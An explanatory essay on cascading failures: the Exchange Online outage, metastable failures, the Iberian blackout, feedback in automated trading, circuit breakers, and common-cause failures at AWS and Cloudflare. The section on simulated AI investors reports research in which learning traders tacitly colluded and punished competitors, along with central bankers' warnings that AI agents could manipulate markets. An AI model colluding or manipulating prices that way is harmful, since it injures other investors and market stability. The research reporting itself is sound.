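On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes for most of a day. Connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services pass through gateway servers, which had stopped responding. The fullest account is Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) of 20 November, which replaced a preliminary version from five days earlier. Both versions are Microsoft's account of its own failure, and they differ on a few points.

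The outage began with a defect in a Windows fix that Microsoft had written only for these gateway servers and started installing in July. Under heavy load, the fix caused lock contention, which iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains as many tasks stalling while they wait for the same shared resource. A server with more processor cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them end up waiting. Microsoft's newest and most powerful servers were therefore the most likely to stall. Its load tests had used older machines with fewer cores and a different mix of traffic, and did not reveal the problem. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

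At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Microsoft keeps two gateway systems of different design so that services can switch between them, and it considers such moves routine. Accounts of the final report disagree about how much traffic moved this time. Teknófilo's *Por qué cayó Microsoft 365* reports that a routing problem in the eastern United States diverted part of the Teams traffic, while Clubic's *Après la panne d’Outlook Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais* reports that it diverted all Teams traffic worldwide. Microsoft now plans to limit these moves to the affected region, which suggests that traffic from other regions also moved.

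Isolated servers in some regions began to fail in the hours that followed, according to *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) by Information Age, which obtained the preliminary report. These failures were a warning, but servers in a fleet this size fail often enough that a few more may not have stood out.

Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, and the final report to planned maintenance. Then North American traffic rose to its daily peak, and the widespread outage began at 16:20 UTC.

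These figures cannot go straight into the redistribution formula, because the defect in effect lowered the load at which a server stopped working. Microsoft states that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the daily peak were together within normal operating limits, and would have caused no disruption without the defect. Part of Microsoft's spare capacity was therefore unusable, and nobody knew. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that utilisation starts at 0.70 and that a server with the defect seizes up at 0.85 instead of 1.00. Losing 14 percent of capacity raises the load to 0.81, and 10 percent more traffic alone raises it to 0.77. Both together raise it to 0.90, which only healthy servers could have carried.

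As servers locked up, the traffic management system sent their users to working servers, which then locked up too. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary of the findings, said that such rerouting "happens often" (Rediff, *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*) and normally makes the service resilient. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. Lamanna appeared to mean the whole fleet, but El Cronista (2026) reports that the final version gives this figure for North America.

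Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of "capacity units" and groups these into regions, with barriers between them that should have contained the damage. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the barriers failed to stop the cascade because of "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. This is a serious gap in his account, because barriers are meant to limit failures that nobody has foreseen. The rerouting itself may have contributed. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) describes traffic moving to healthy servers worldwide, and a boundary between regions offers little protection if one region's users can overload another's servers.

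Engineers took three hours to establish that the load on the servers was high because many other servers were missing, not because users were sending more traffic. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move to the other gateway, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online had too much traffic to move, so one blocked gateway stopped email for nearly everyone, which Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) calls "the uncomfortable lesson".

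Press reports put the outage at anywhere from 12 hours to more than a day. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the final report dates the impact from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC on 13 November, or 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, after clearing the email backlog.

IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations because of the outage and that some staff went back to paper records. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion, but any such figure depends heavily on how much of the delayed work people did later.

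Microsoft admits in its final report that some messages to personal Outlook.com accounts expired before delivery. The accounts had been inactive for more than 30 days, and the senders received failure notices. Microsoft found no lost business email. Clubic points out that the admission comes a few pages after the report's opening assurance that no email was lost, which several news outlets repeated. Some of Microsoft's security tools also fell behind, so malicious messages stayed in inboxes for longer than usual.

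### Why restarted servers failed again

The restarted servers stopped responding again as soon as they received traffic, even though restarting had cleared their queues. This also happened in the hours after 22:00 UTC, when the American working day was ending.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues described this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, an overload persists after its trigger has gone because the overload itself creates more work or makes the system less efficient. Retries are the simplest example. Suppose a database can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A network fault makes the requests time out, and each user's software sends its request again. The database now receives 1,400 requests a second, so requests keep timing out and the software keeps resending them. This can continue for hours after a ten-second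 fault.

To end the overload, operators have to cut the original requests below 500 a second, so that the total stays within capacity even if every request is sent twice. In this example the database is stable below 500 requests a second and vulnerable between 500 and 1,000, though it works equally well in both ranges until something disturbs it. Removing one trigger leaves the system open to all the others, so Bronson and his co-authors regard the feedback that sustains the overload, rather than the trigger, as the root cause.

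The pattern seems to be fairly common. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Lexiang Huang and colleagues examined 22 such incidents at 11 organisations and found that retries helped sustain more than half of them. They also attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade to metastable failure. They worked largely from reports that companies chose to publish, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen across the industry.

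The Microsoft outage fits the description reasonably well. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* presents traffic data from Kentik, a network monitoring company, showing that users' software complicated the recovery by repeatedly trying to connect. The defect was still on the servers and made them easier to overload, so this isn't a pure case. Restarting the servers didn't fix the defect or clear the waiting traffic.

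Microsoft's automated recovery could not cope with so many unresponsive servers at once. Its usual tools for undoing a change didn't work quickly either, because the change was months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the old behaviour. Starting at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, they took groups of servers out of service, restarted them, installed the update, restarted them again and then let traffic back in gradually. Some groups contained more than half of a region's capacity. Service in Europe returned to normal at 11:35 UTC, and Outlook on the web recovered worldwide at 14:17 UTC.

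### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. This was also a cascade, but it came from voltage rising too high rather than from an overload, according to the final report (2026) of an expert panel appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Too much of it in one area pushes the voltage up. Power stations and heavily loaded transmission lines can absorb the excess, but lightly loaded lines add to it.

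In the half hour before the blackout, voltage and power flows on the grid swung up and down during two separate periods. Operators calmed these oscillations with steps that included cutting exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Many solar and wind plants were running in a mode that did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and they absorbed less reactive power when they cut their output.

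At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. More plants in the south and west disconnected over the next 20 seconds or so, bringing the loss to over 2,000 megawatts. Many plants have equipment that disconnects them when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. But each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines, so the voltage rose further and reached the limits of other plants. The whole system collapsed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

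The panel found several causes: the oscillations, weak control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how operators regulated voltage, rapid cuts in output and the disconnections. Perrow classed power grids as linear systems, in which operators can follow what is happening. That is hard to reconcile with this case, in which the response to one problem contributed to another.

The formula for servers doesn't describe this cascade, since the plants that stayed on were not failing from too much work. But in both events, a protective response that made sense for one component (rerouting at Microsoft, disconnection in Spain) worsened conditions for the next.

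### Shedding load and isolating faults

Load shedding means refusing some work so that the rest can continue. The FAA's ground stop was an example, and power grids do it by cutting off some customers. On 4 November 2006, a fault in Germany split the European grid into three parts, and the western part was short by nearly 9,000 megawatts. Automatic equipment cut off about 15 million households, and operators restored normal supply in less than two hours. Without those cuts, the blackout could have covered much of western Europe.

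The earlier a site sheds load, the less it has to shed. In the example with 88 servers' worth of work and 86 servers, turning away just over 2 percent of requests would have prevented the cascade. Once half of the original 100 servers have failed, the site has to turn away 43 percent. But refusing customers is hardest to justify at the start, because almost everything is still working. Investigators of the August 2003 blackout, which hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada, concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented it, but the local operators did not realise how serious the situation was.

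Automatic shedding avoids this hesitation, but it has to respond to the right problem. In Spain and Portugal, automatic equipment disconnected customers in the last seconds because the frequency of the current was falling, which is a sign of too little generation. Disconnecting customers is the standard remedy for a shortage, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. The system's voltage was already too high, and the disconnections did not stop the collapse.

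Cutting off a household removes its demand, but when a request is refused or goes unanswered, software may send it again a moment later. Engineers therefore program it to wait longer after each attempt, and to vary the waits slightly so that the requests don't all return together. Microsoft says it will also protect recovering servers from overload, according to IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026).

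Isolation means cutting the links along which a failure spreads. On 28 April 2025, the electrical connections between France and Spain disconnected automatically at 12:33:21, and the rest of the continent kept its power apart from a brief disturbance in a small part of France. Isolation works if each side can manage on its own. France had ample generation without Spain, but Spain and Portugal could not stabilise themselves, so isolation did not prevent their blackout. It must also cut every important route, including those that exist to help in an emergency.

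Microsoft plans to divide its gateway servers in early 2027 into separate pools for different services, so that a surge in Teams traffic can't block email. Today, a busy service can borrow servers that another isn't using. With separate pools, each service will need enough spare servers for its own peak traffic, so Microsoft will have to keep more of them idle to handle the same surges.

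## Automated traders that react to one another

The price of a financial asset links everyone who holds it. When one trader sells, the price falls and the others' holdings lose value. Many trading programs have a rule for responding to such a loss, and often the rule is to sell. If enough programs follow similar rules, the market can fall much further than the news justifies, even though every program works as its designers intended.

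### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose bad news lowers a share price by s percent, and every 1 percent fall triggers automatic sales that lower it by a further g percent. The first round of sales lowers the price by gs, the next by g²s, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total fall is

s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s / (1 − g)

If each fall in price triggers selling that causes a further fall g times as large, an initial fall of 1 percent grows to a total of 2 percent at g = 0.5 and 10 percent at g = 0.9. These totals come from adding the percentages, which is accurate only for small falls. At g = 1, each round of selling is as large as the one before, so the price keeps falling until other buyers arrive.

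The total fall is very sensitive to g when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 only increases the fall from 2 percent to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the fall from 10 percent to 20. A market that drifts slowly towards g = 1 gives some warning, because its everyday swings get larger. But g can also jump, since it depends on buyers as well as sellers. If programs sell $900 million of shares for every 1 percent fall, and it takes $1.8 billion of sales to lower the price by 1 percent, then g is 0.5. If half the buyers then withdraw, $900 million of sales lowers the price by 1 percent, and g rises to 1 although no seller has changed anything.

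Investors who buy when prices look cheap reduce g, and on most days there are enough of them to keep it low. But they may need minutes or hours to decide, while programs sell in fractions of a second. So g can exceed 1 for a few minutes and still be low over a whole day, which would produce a deep fall followed by a quick recovery.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The best-known early example is portfolio insurance, a strategy that many American pension funds used in the 1980s to limit their losses. A computer calculated how much the fund should sell as the market fell and buy back as it rose. The fund usually sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of share prices, because they were cheaper and quicker to trade than the shares. The strategy could work well for one fund, but when the market fell, all the insured funds would want to sell at the same time.

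A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady estimated that $60 billion to $90 billion was under portfolio insurance by October 1987. After a 10 percent fall in the market, a typical program called for selling about a fifth of the portfolio, which came to at least $12 billion across all programs. The market fell by roughly 10 percent between 14 and 16 October, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend. Other traders knew more sales were coming. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost 22.6 percent, its largest one-day fall. A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint gives the usual reading, that automatic selling turned a correction into a crash.

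Richard Roll (1988) compared 23 national stock markets and found that all of them fell in October 1987, most by more than the American market, although few had much portfolio insurance. So portfolio insurance can't explain the worldwide fall, but it may have made the American fall faster.

Gérard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, one of the strategy's inventors, suggested in 1990 how a modest amount of insurance could do a lot of damage. Investors who see heavy selling may hold off buying because they think the sellers know something bad. If they knew a formula was behind the sales, more would buy. Announcing mechanical sales in advance could therefore reduce g, unless other traders used the announcement to sell first.

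### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. That September, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which its staff wrote with the SEC.

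Share prices had been falling all day because of the Greek debt crisis. The value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Two minutes later a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls.

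The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The idea was presumably to sell more when the market was busy and could absorb more. The company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, but using human traders as well as programs that took price into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

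High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. These firms use fast computers to buy and resell within seconds or minutes, and avoid holding much at once. By 2:41 they had built up about 3,300 contracts, and then started selling. Other firms bought futures while selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

With few buyers willing to hold the contracts for long, the high-frequency traders began trading them among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then the waiting buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to $58 million, less than 1 percent of their value that morning. The regulators concluded that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", the ease of trading without moving the price much.

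The selling program relied on exactly that indicator. It counted every trade in the previous minute, including resales of contracts it had just sold. Suppose each of its contracts changed hands k times within a minute. The program would then add 0.09k contracts to its sales in the next minute for each one it had sold. At k = 2 this is a small effect. At k = 11 the program replaces nearly every contract it sells with another sale, even if nobody wants to keep the contracts. (The values of k are for illustration.)

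At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. It was meant to act when stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, could set off one another. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

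Individual shares fared worse. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check whether the data was right. Without these firms, orders were filled at "stub quotes", token offers at absurd prices that nobody expected to be used. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent, while some others sold for $100,000. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but people who had sold at a 50 percent discount had no right to a cancellation. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by 3 p.m., so the failure was brittle but not catastrophic, though it may have been for some of those sellers.

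### How much the selling program and spoofing mattered

The Chicago exchange disputed the emphasis on the selling program, saying that it accounted for less than 9 percent of trading while it was running and made more than half of its sales while the price was rising. This matches the regulators' own figures, which show that the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the price hit bottom and the other 40,000 afterwards. The second batch was larger and did no visible harm, which suggests that the supply of buyers mattered at least as much as the size of the sale. The program and other long-term sellers together sold over 80,000 contracts net in those first 13 minutes, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000.

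*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, examines the part high-frequency traders played in the crash of 6 May 2010. It uses exchange records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, and sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how each one traded. Only 16 met its definition of a high-frequency trader. These accounts behaved much the same during the crash as on ordinary days, holding a few thousand contracts at most and selling quickly when the price moved against them. The paper concludes that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, though an earlier version said their response made prices more volatile. Nothing had to go wrong with these traders for their usual behaviour, which was harmless in normal conditions, to become unhelpful when a very large seller appeared.

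In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to cause the crash. He had used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders one plans to cancel in order to mislead other traders. On the day of the crash, his fake orders at times made up more than a fifth of the sell orders waiting in the E-mini. Such orders can lower g's safety margin without any sale, because other programs treat them as a sign that prices will fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016, but the plea does not establish how much he contributed to the crash. He turned the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash.

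Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) reconstructed the order book and found it highly unlikely that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. They blamed the large sale and the nervous market. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen (2019) put more weight on a breakdown in trading between the futures and share markets, which cut E-mini sellers off from the larger pool of share buyers.

The explanations are easier to reconcile if we separate what started the fall from what made it larger. In a market with g near 1, many different shocks could start a crash, much as with the overloaded servers that Bronson et al. described. But that doesn't excuse the designers of the selling program, who could easily have given it a price limit.

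### Simulated AI investors

The programs of 1987 and 2010 followed rules that people had written. Newer ones can learn their own rules or reason from written instructions, so it is harder to predict how a group of them will behave. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) bulletin, reports a test of two kinds of AI investor in a simulated mutual fund. In each round, every investor decides whether to stay in the fund or take its money out. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever they do, and if it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone leaves. In between, it is sensible for each investor to do what most of the others do.

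Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. All of these investors learned to leave the fund, even when the economy was so strong that a run could not endanger it. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

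In a simplified example, staying pays 10 in nine rounds out of ten and nothing in the tenth, for an average of 9, while leaving always pays 5. A program has learned to value staying at 9. Then the fund defaults, and the program averages its old estimate with the new result of zero, giving 4.5. Because this is less than 5, the program leaves and no longer finds out what staying would have paid. Only an occasional random trial can correct the mistake, and designers usually make such trials rarer as training goes on. In the fund game, many programs can make the same mistake, and in the middle range their exits make the fund more likely to fail.

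The other investors were large language models, which received a description of the situation and reasoned about it in text. None of them left when the economy was strong. In the middle range, identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Some stayed and some left, so the number leaving was hard to predict. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' beliefs became more alike and they tended to take the same action. The private information made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

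*Ex Machina* (2026), the working paper behind the bulletin, concludes that the type of AI is a first-order influence on financial stability. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one stylised game, in which investors only choose between staying and leaving and have no managers or risk limits. The game is better evidence that two types of program can behave very differently in the same conditions than of how often either would cause a run. It also complicates the common worry that copies of one language model will all act alike, because the copies acted differently when the situation was ambiguous. However, they agreed when they had private information of a kind that real investors also have.

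AI traders might also learn to exploit the feedback. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Research by Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou of the Wharton School shows how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). Bradford De Long and colleagues (1990) showed how one speculator could profit from such investors by buying early, letting the rising price draw them in, and then selling to them. Coordination would let several speculators move the price together instead of competing the profit away.

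An earlier study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji makes this more plausible. They let Q-learning traders with inside knowledge of an asset's value trade in a simulated market. The traders learned to hold back and share high profits, though nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. In some conditions they learned to punish one another for trading too aggressively. In others they learned too much from bad results and became too cautious, much like the investors who fled the fund. Programs in such simulations can practise for very many rounds in a market whose rules never change, which no real trader can do.

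### What central banks warned of in 2026

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She added that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, said that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent did what its owner intended (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). The committee also said that important financial functions still made only limited use of such agents.

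One committee member, Jonathan Hall, was already making this case in a 2024 speech, saying that trading agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated (summarised in the newsletter FIN). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

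Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning in Milan on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he argued that traders who rely on a few models with overlapping training data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw could disrupt the whole market. He also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. The broadcaster CNA adds that he was concerned that self-learning programs could manipulate markets, a warning he had also given in a Federal Reserve speech (2025) a year earlier.

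Barr's warning about bank runs may be the more pressing one. An agent managing a customer's savings could notice signs of trouble at a bank and move the money at once, perhaps before the bank's own staff knew a run had started. People can already move money quickly, as when Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023. But many depositors never check on their bank, and their inattention helps slow a run.

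In research published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026, 46 percent of respondents to the full survey had AI agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. These figures cover all kinds of work in financial firms, so they are limited evidence about trading. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos to learn more before adoption spreads. The project puts AI portfolio managers into a simulated market and examines which design features lead to herding.

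### Circuit breakers and a market-wide off switch

A market circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. American exchanges adopted market-wide breakers after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. A halt interrupts the rounds of selling and gives slower buyers time to arrive, which should lower g.

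The five-second pause in 2010 is the most striking evidence in favour of trading pauses. The futures price had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes, and it began to recover within seconds of the pause. Bargain hunters may have been about to buy anyway, but the timing suggests that the pause helped. However, it covered only the futures, and many of the worst trades in individual shares happened after the futures had started to recover.

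The market-wide breakers had a larger test in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered them on four days. Each time, trading halted after the index fell 7 percent, and the index never reached the 13 percent fall that would have triggered a second halt, though it closed 12 percent down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading and found no significant sign of a rush to sell before them. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

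The opposing argument is that an expected halt speeds up selling. Someone who needs to sell today and sees the price nearing the limit has a reason to sell now, before trading halts. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam (1994) modelled this "magnet effect". In a later model, Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a circuit breaker can make the price more likely to reach the limit that triggers it.

In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it hit both within half an hour of the opening, reaching the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that night. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching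 end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the breaker was not the only cause of the falls. But because the limits were only two percentage points apart, investors who had not sold before the pause could expect to have only minutes to sell after it. The American limits are further apart, and the 2010 pause was too short to trap anyone.

Halting one asset while related ones keep trading can also drive their prices apart. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced pauses for individual securities. On 24 August 2015, these rules triggered nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it held couldn't do so when either was halted, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

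In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets might need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Anand and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers as a possible safeguard. Switching off only the AI traders could backfire, because programs do much of the buying as well as the selling. Stopping everyone at once avoids the problem seen in 2010, when many firms switched off their own programs at about the same moment, each for a sensible reason, and shares in sound companies traded for a cent as a result.

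A general halt would work less well for markets than the ground stop did for air traffic, because it leaves every debt and unwanted position in place. Knight Capital would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may also have to find cash for their lenders during the halt, and if they can't sell shares, they will try to sell something else. A short pause with a known reopening time limits this pressure, but it may be too short to find and fix a faulty model that many firms use.

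## Shared components that fail everywhere at once

A model that many firms use can fail at all of them on the same day, without the failure spreading from one firm to the next. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for the same reason. Adding backups doesn't help if they contain the same flaw.

The nuclear industry did much of the early work on this problem. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline on modelling it to a 1975 American reactor safety study. To identify components that might fail together, analysts at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, look for similarities in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and surroundings.

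### The beta factor

Suppose a plant has three pumps, any one of which can do the job, and each fails to start 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or once in a million attempts. But suppose 10 percent of each pump's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a wrong setting that one technician applied to every pump. The beta-factor model gives the probability that all of them fail:

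P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Here q is the probability that one unit fails, n is the number of units, and β (beta) is the fraction of a unit's failures that have a common cause. With q = 0.01, β = 0.1 and n = 3, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than one in a million. The pumps therefore fail together about once in a thousand attempts, which is about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

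A fourth pump would barely change the risk, because n appears only in the second term. Halving β, perhaps by having different crews set the pumps, would nearly halve the risk.

The model is crude. PTC's software manual *Common Cause Failure Models* explains that it counts only failures of single units and of the whole group, so it leaves out a cause that disables two pumps of three. β is also hard to estimate, because shared failures are rare in well-run systems. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very high reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

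### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On 20 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted many AWS services for more than 14 hours. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the failure interrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming and crippled the messaging app Signal for hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS updates its DNS records automatically as it adds and removes equipment. One program, the Planner, writes plans for where traffic should go, and three copies of another, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. The copies run in separate zones of the region so that updates continue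 if one fails.

The failure came from an unlikely sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
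4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up of very old plans. This deleted the plan that was now in use, leaving DynamoDB's DNS record empty.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Programs that used the database's main public address immediately began failing to connect. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so staff had to repair them by hand. They identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes and restored the records after just over two and a half hours. The backlog and overload that followed accounted for most of the rest of the outage.

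Having three Enactors protected AWS against losing one of them, but all three changed the same record. A single Enactor applying plans in order would not have had this race. AWS used one plan for the whole region because this made it simpler to manage servers that several addresses share.

Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them, though updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. But some dependencies crossed regional boundaries. Customers of Redshift, another AWS database, could not run queries with certain login credentials anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the software look up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because an account system was returning invalid data. The site's designers had prepared for that system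 failing to respond, but not for invalid responses.

AWS later switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. This suggests that other regions had the same defect, but the timing that triggered it had not yet occurred there.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019, and it published a detailed account the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

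One Cloudflare service estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. It relies on a file listing the traits, or "features", its model considers. A database query generated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it rapidly to every machine on the network because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, which made the query return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had a fixed limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the latest version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when it tried to load it. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.)

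Customers' traffic began failing at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers started investigating a minute later. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, found that a significant percentage of the services it tracked were returning errors within minutes. The mistake had already reached the whole network, so Cloudflare's engineers had no small group of affected machines to isolate. They did not stop distributing new files until 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again at 14:30, about three hours after the failures began.

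Engineers had been updating the database one part at a time, which normally limits a mistake to a few machines. But each file went to the whole network, and it was bad if the query had run on an updated part of the database and good otherwise. Cloudflare's services therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Its status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

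Cloudflare happened to be running two versions of its traffic software, and both received the same bad file. The older version did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also turned away real visitors. Customers on that version who did not use the scores noticed nothing. At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by moving two internal services to an older version.

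Sending each file to a few machines first would have given Cloudflare time to stop the faulty one, but it would also delay new defences against bots. Machines could also keep using their last working file when a new one fails to load, with little loss of speed. Cloudflare plans to treat its own generated files as cautiously as files from customers, and to add more switches for turning off features across the network. Those switches also need careful testing, since they reach every machine at once. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. Other companies have had similar failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.

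### When firms share an algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations rely on the same algorithm to make decisions. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing has gone wrong.

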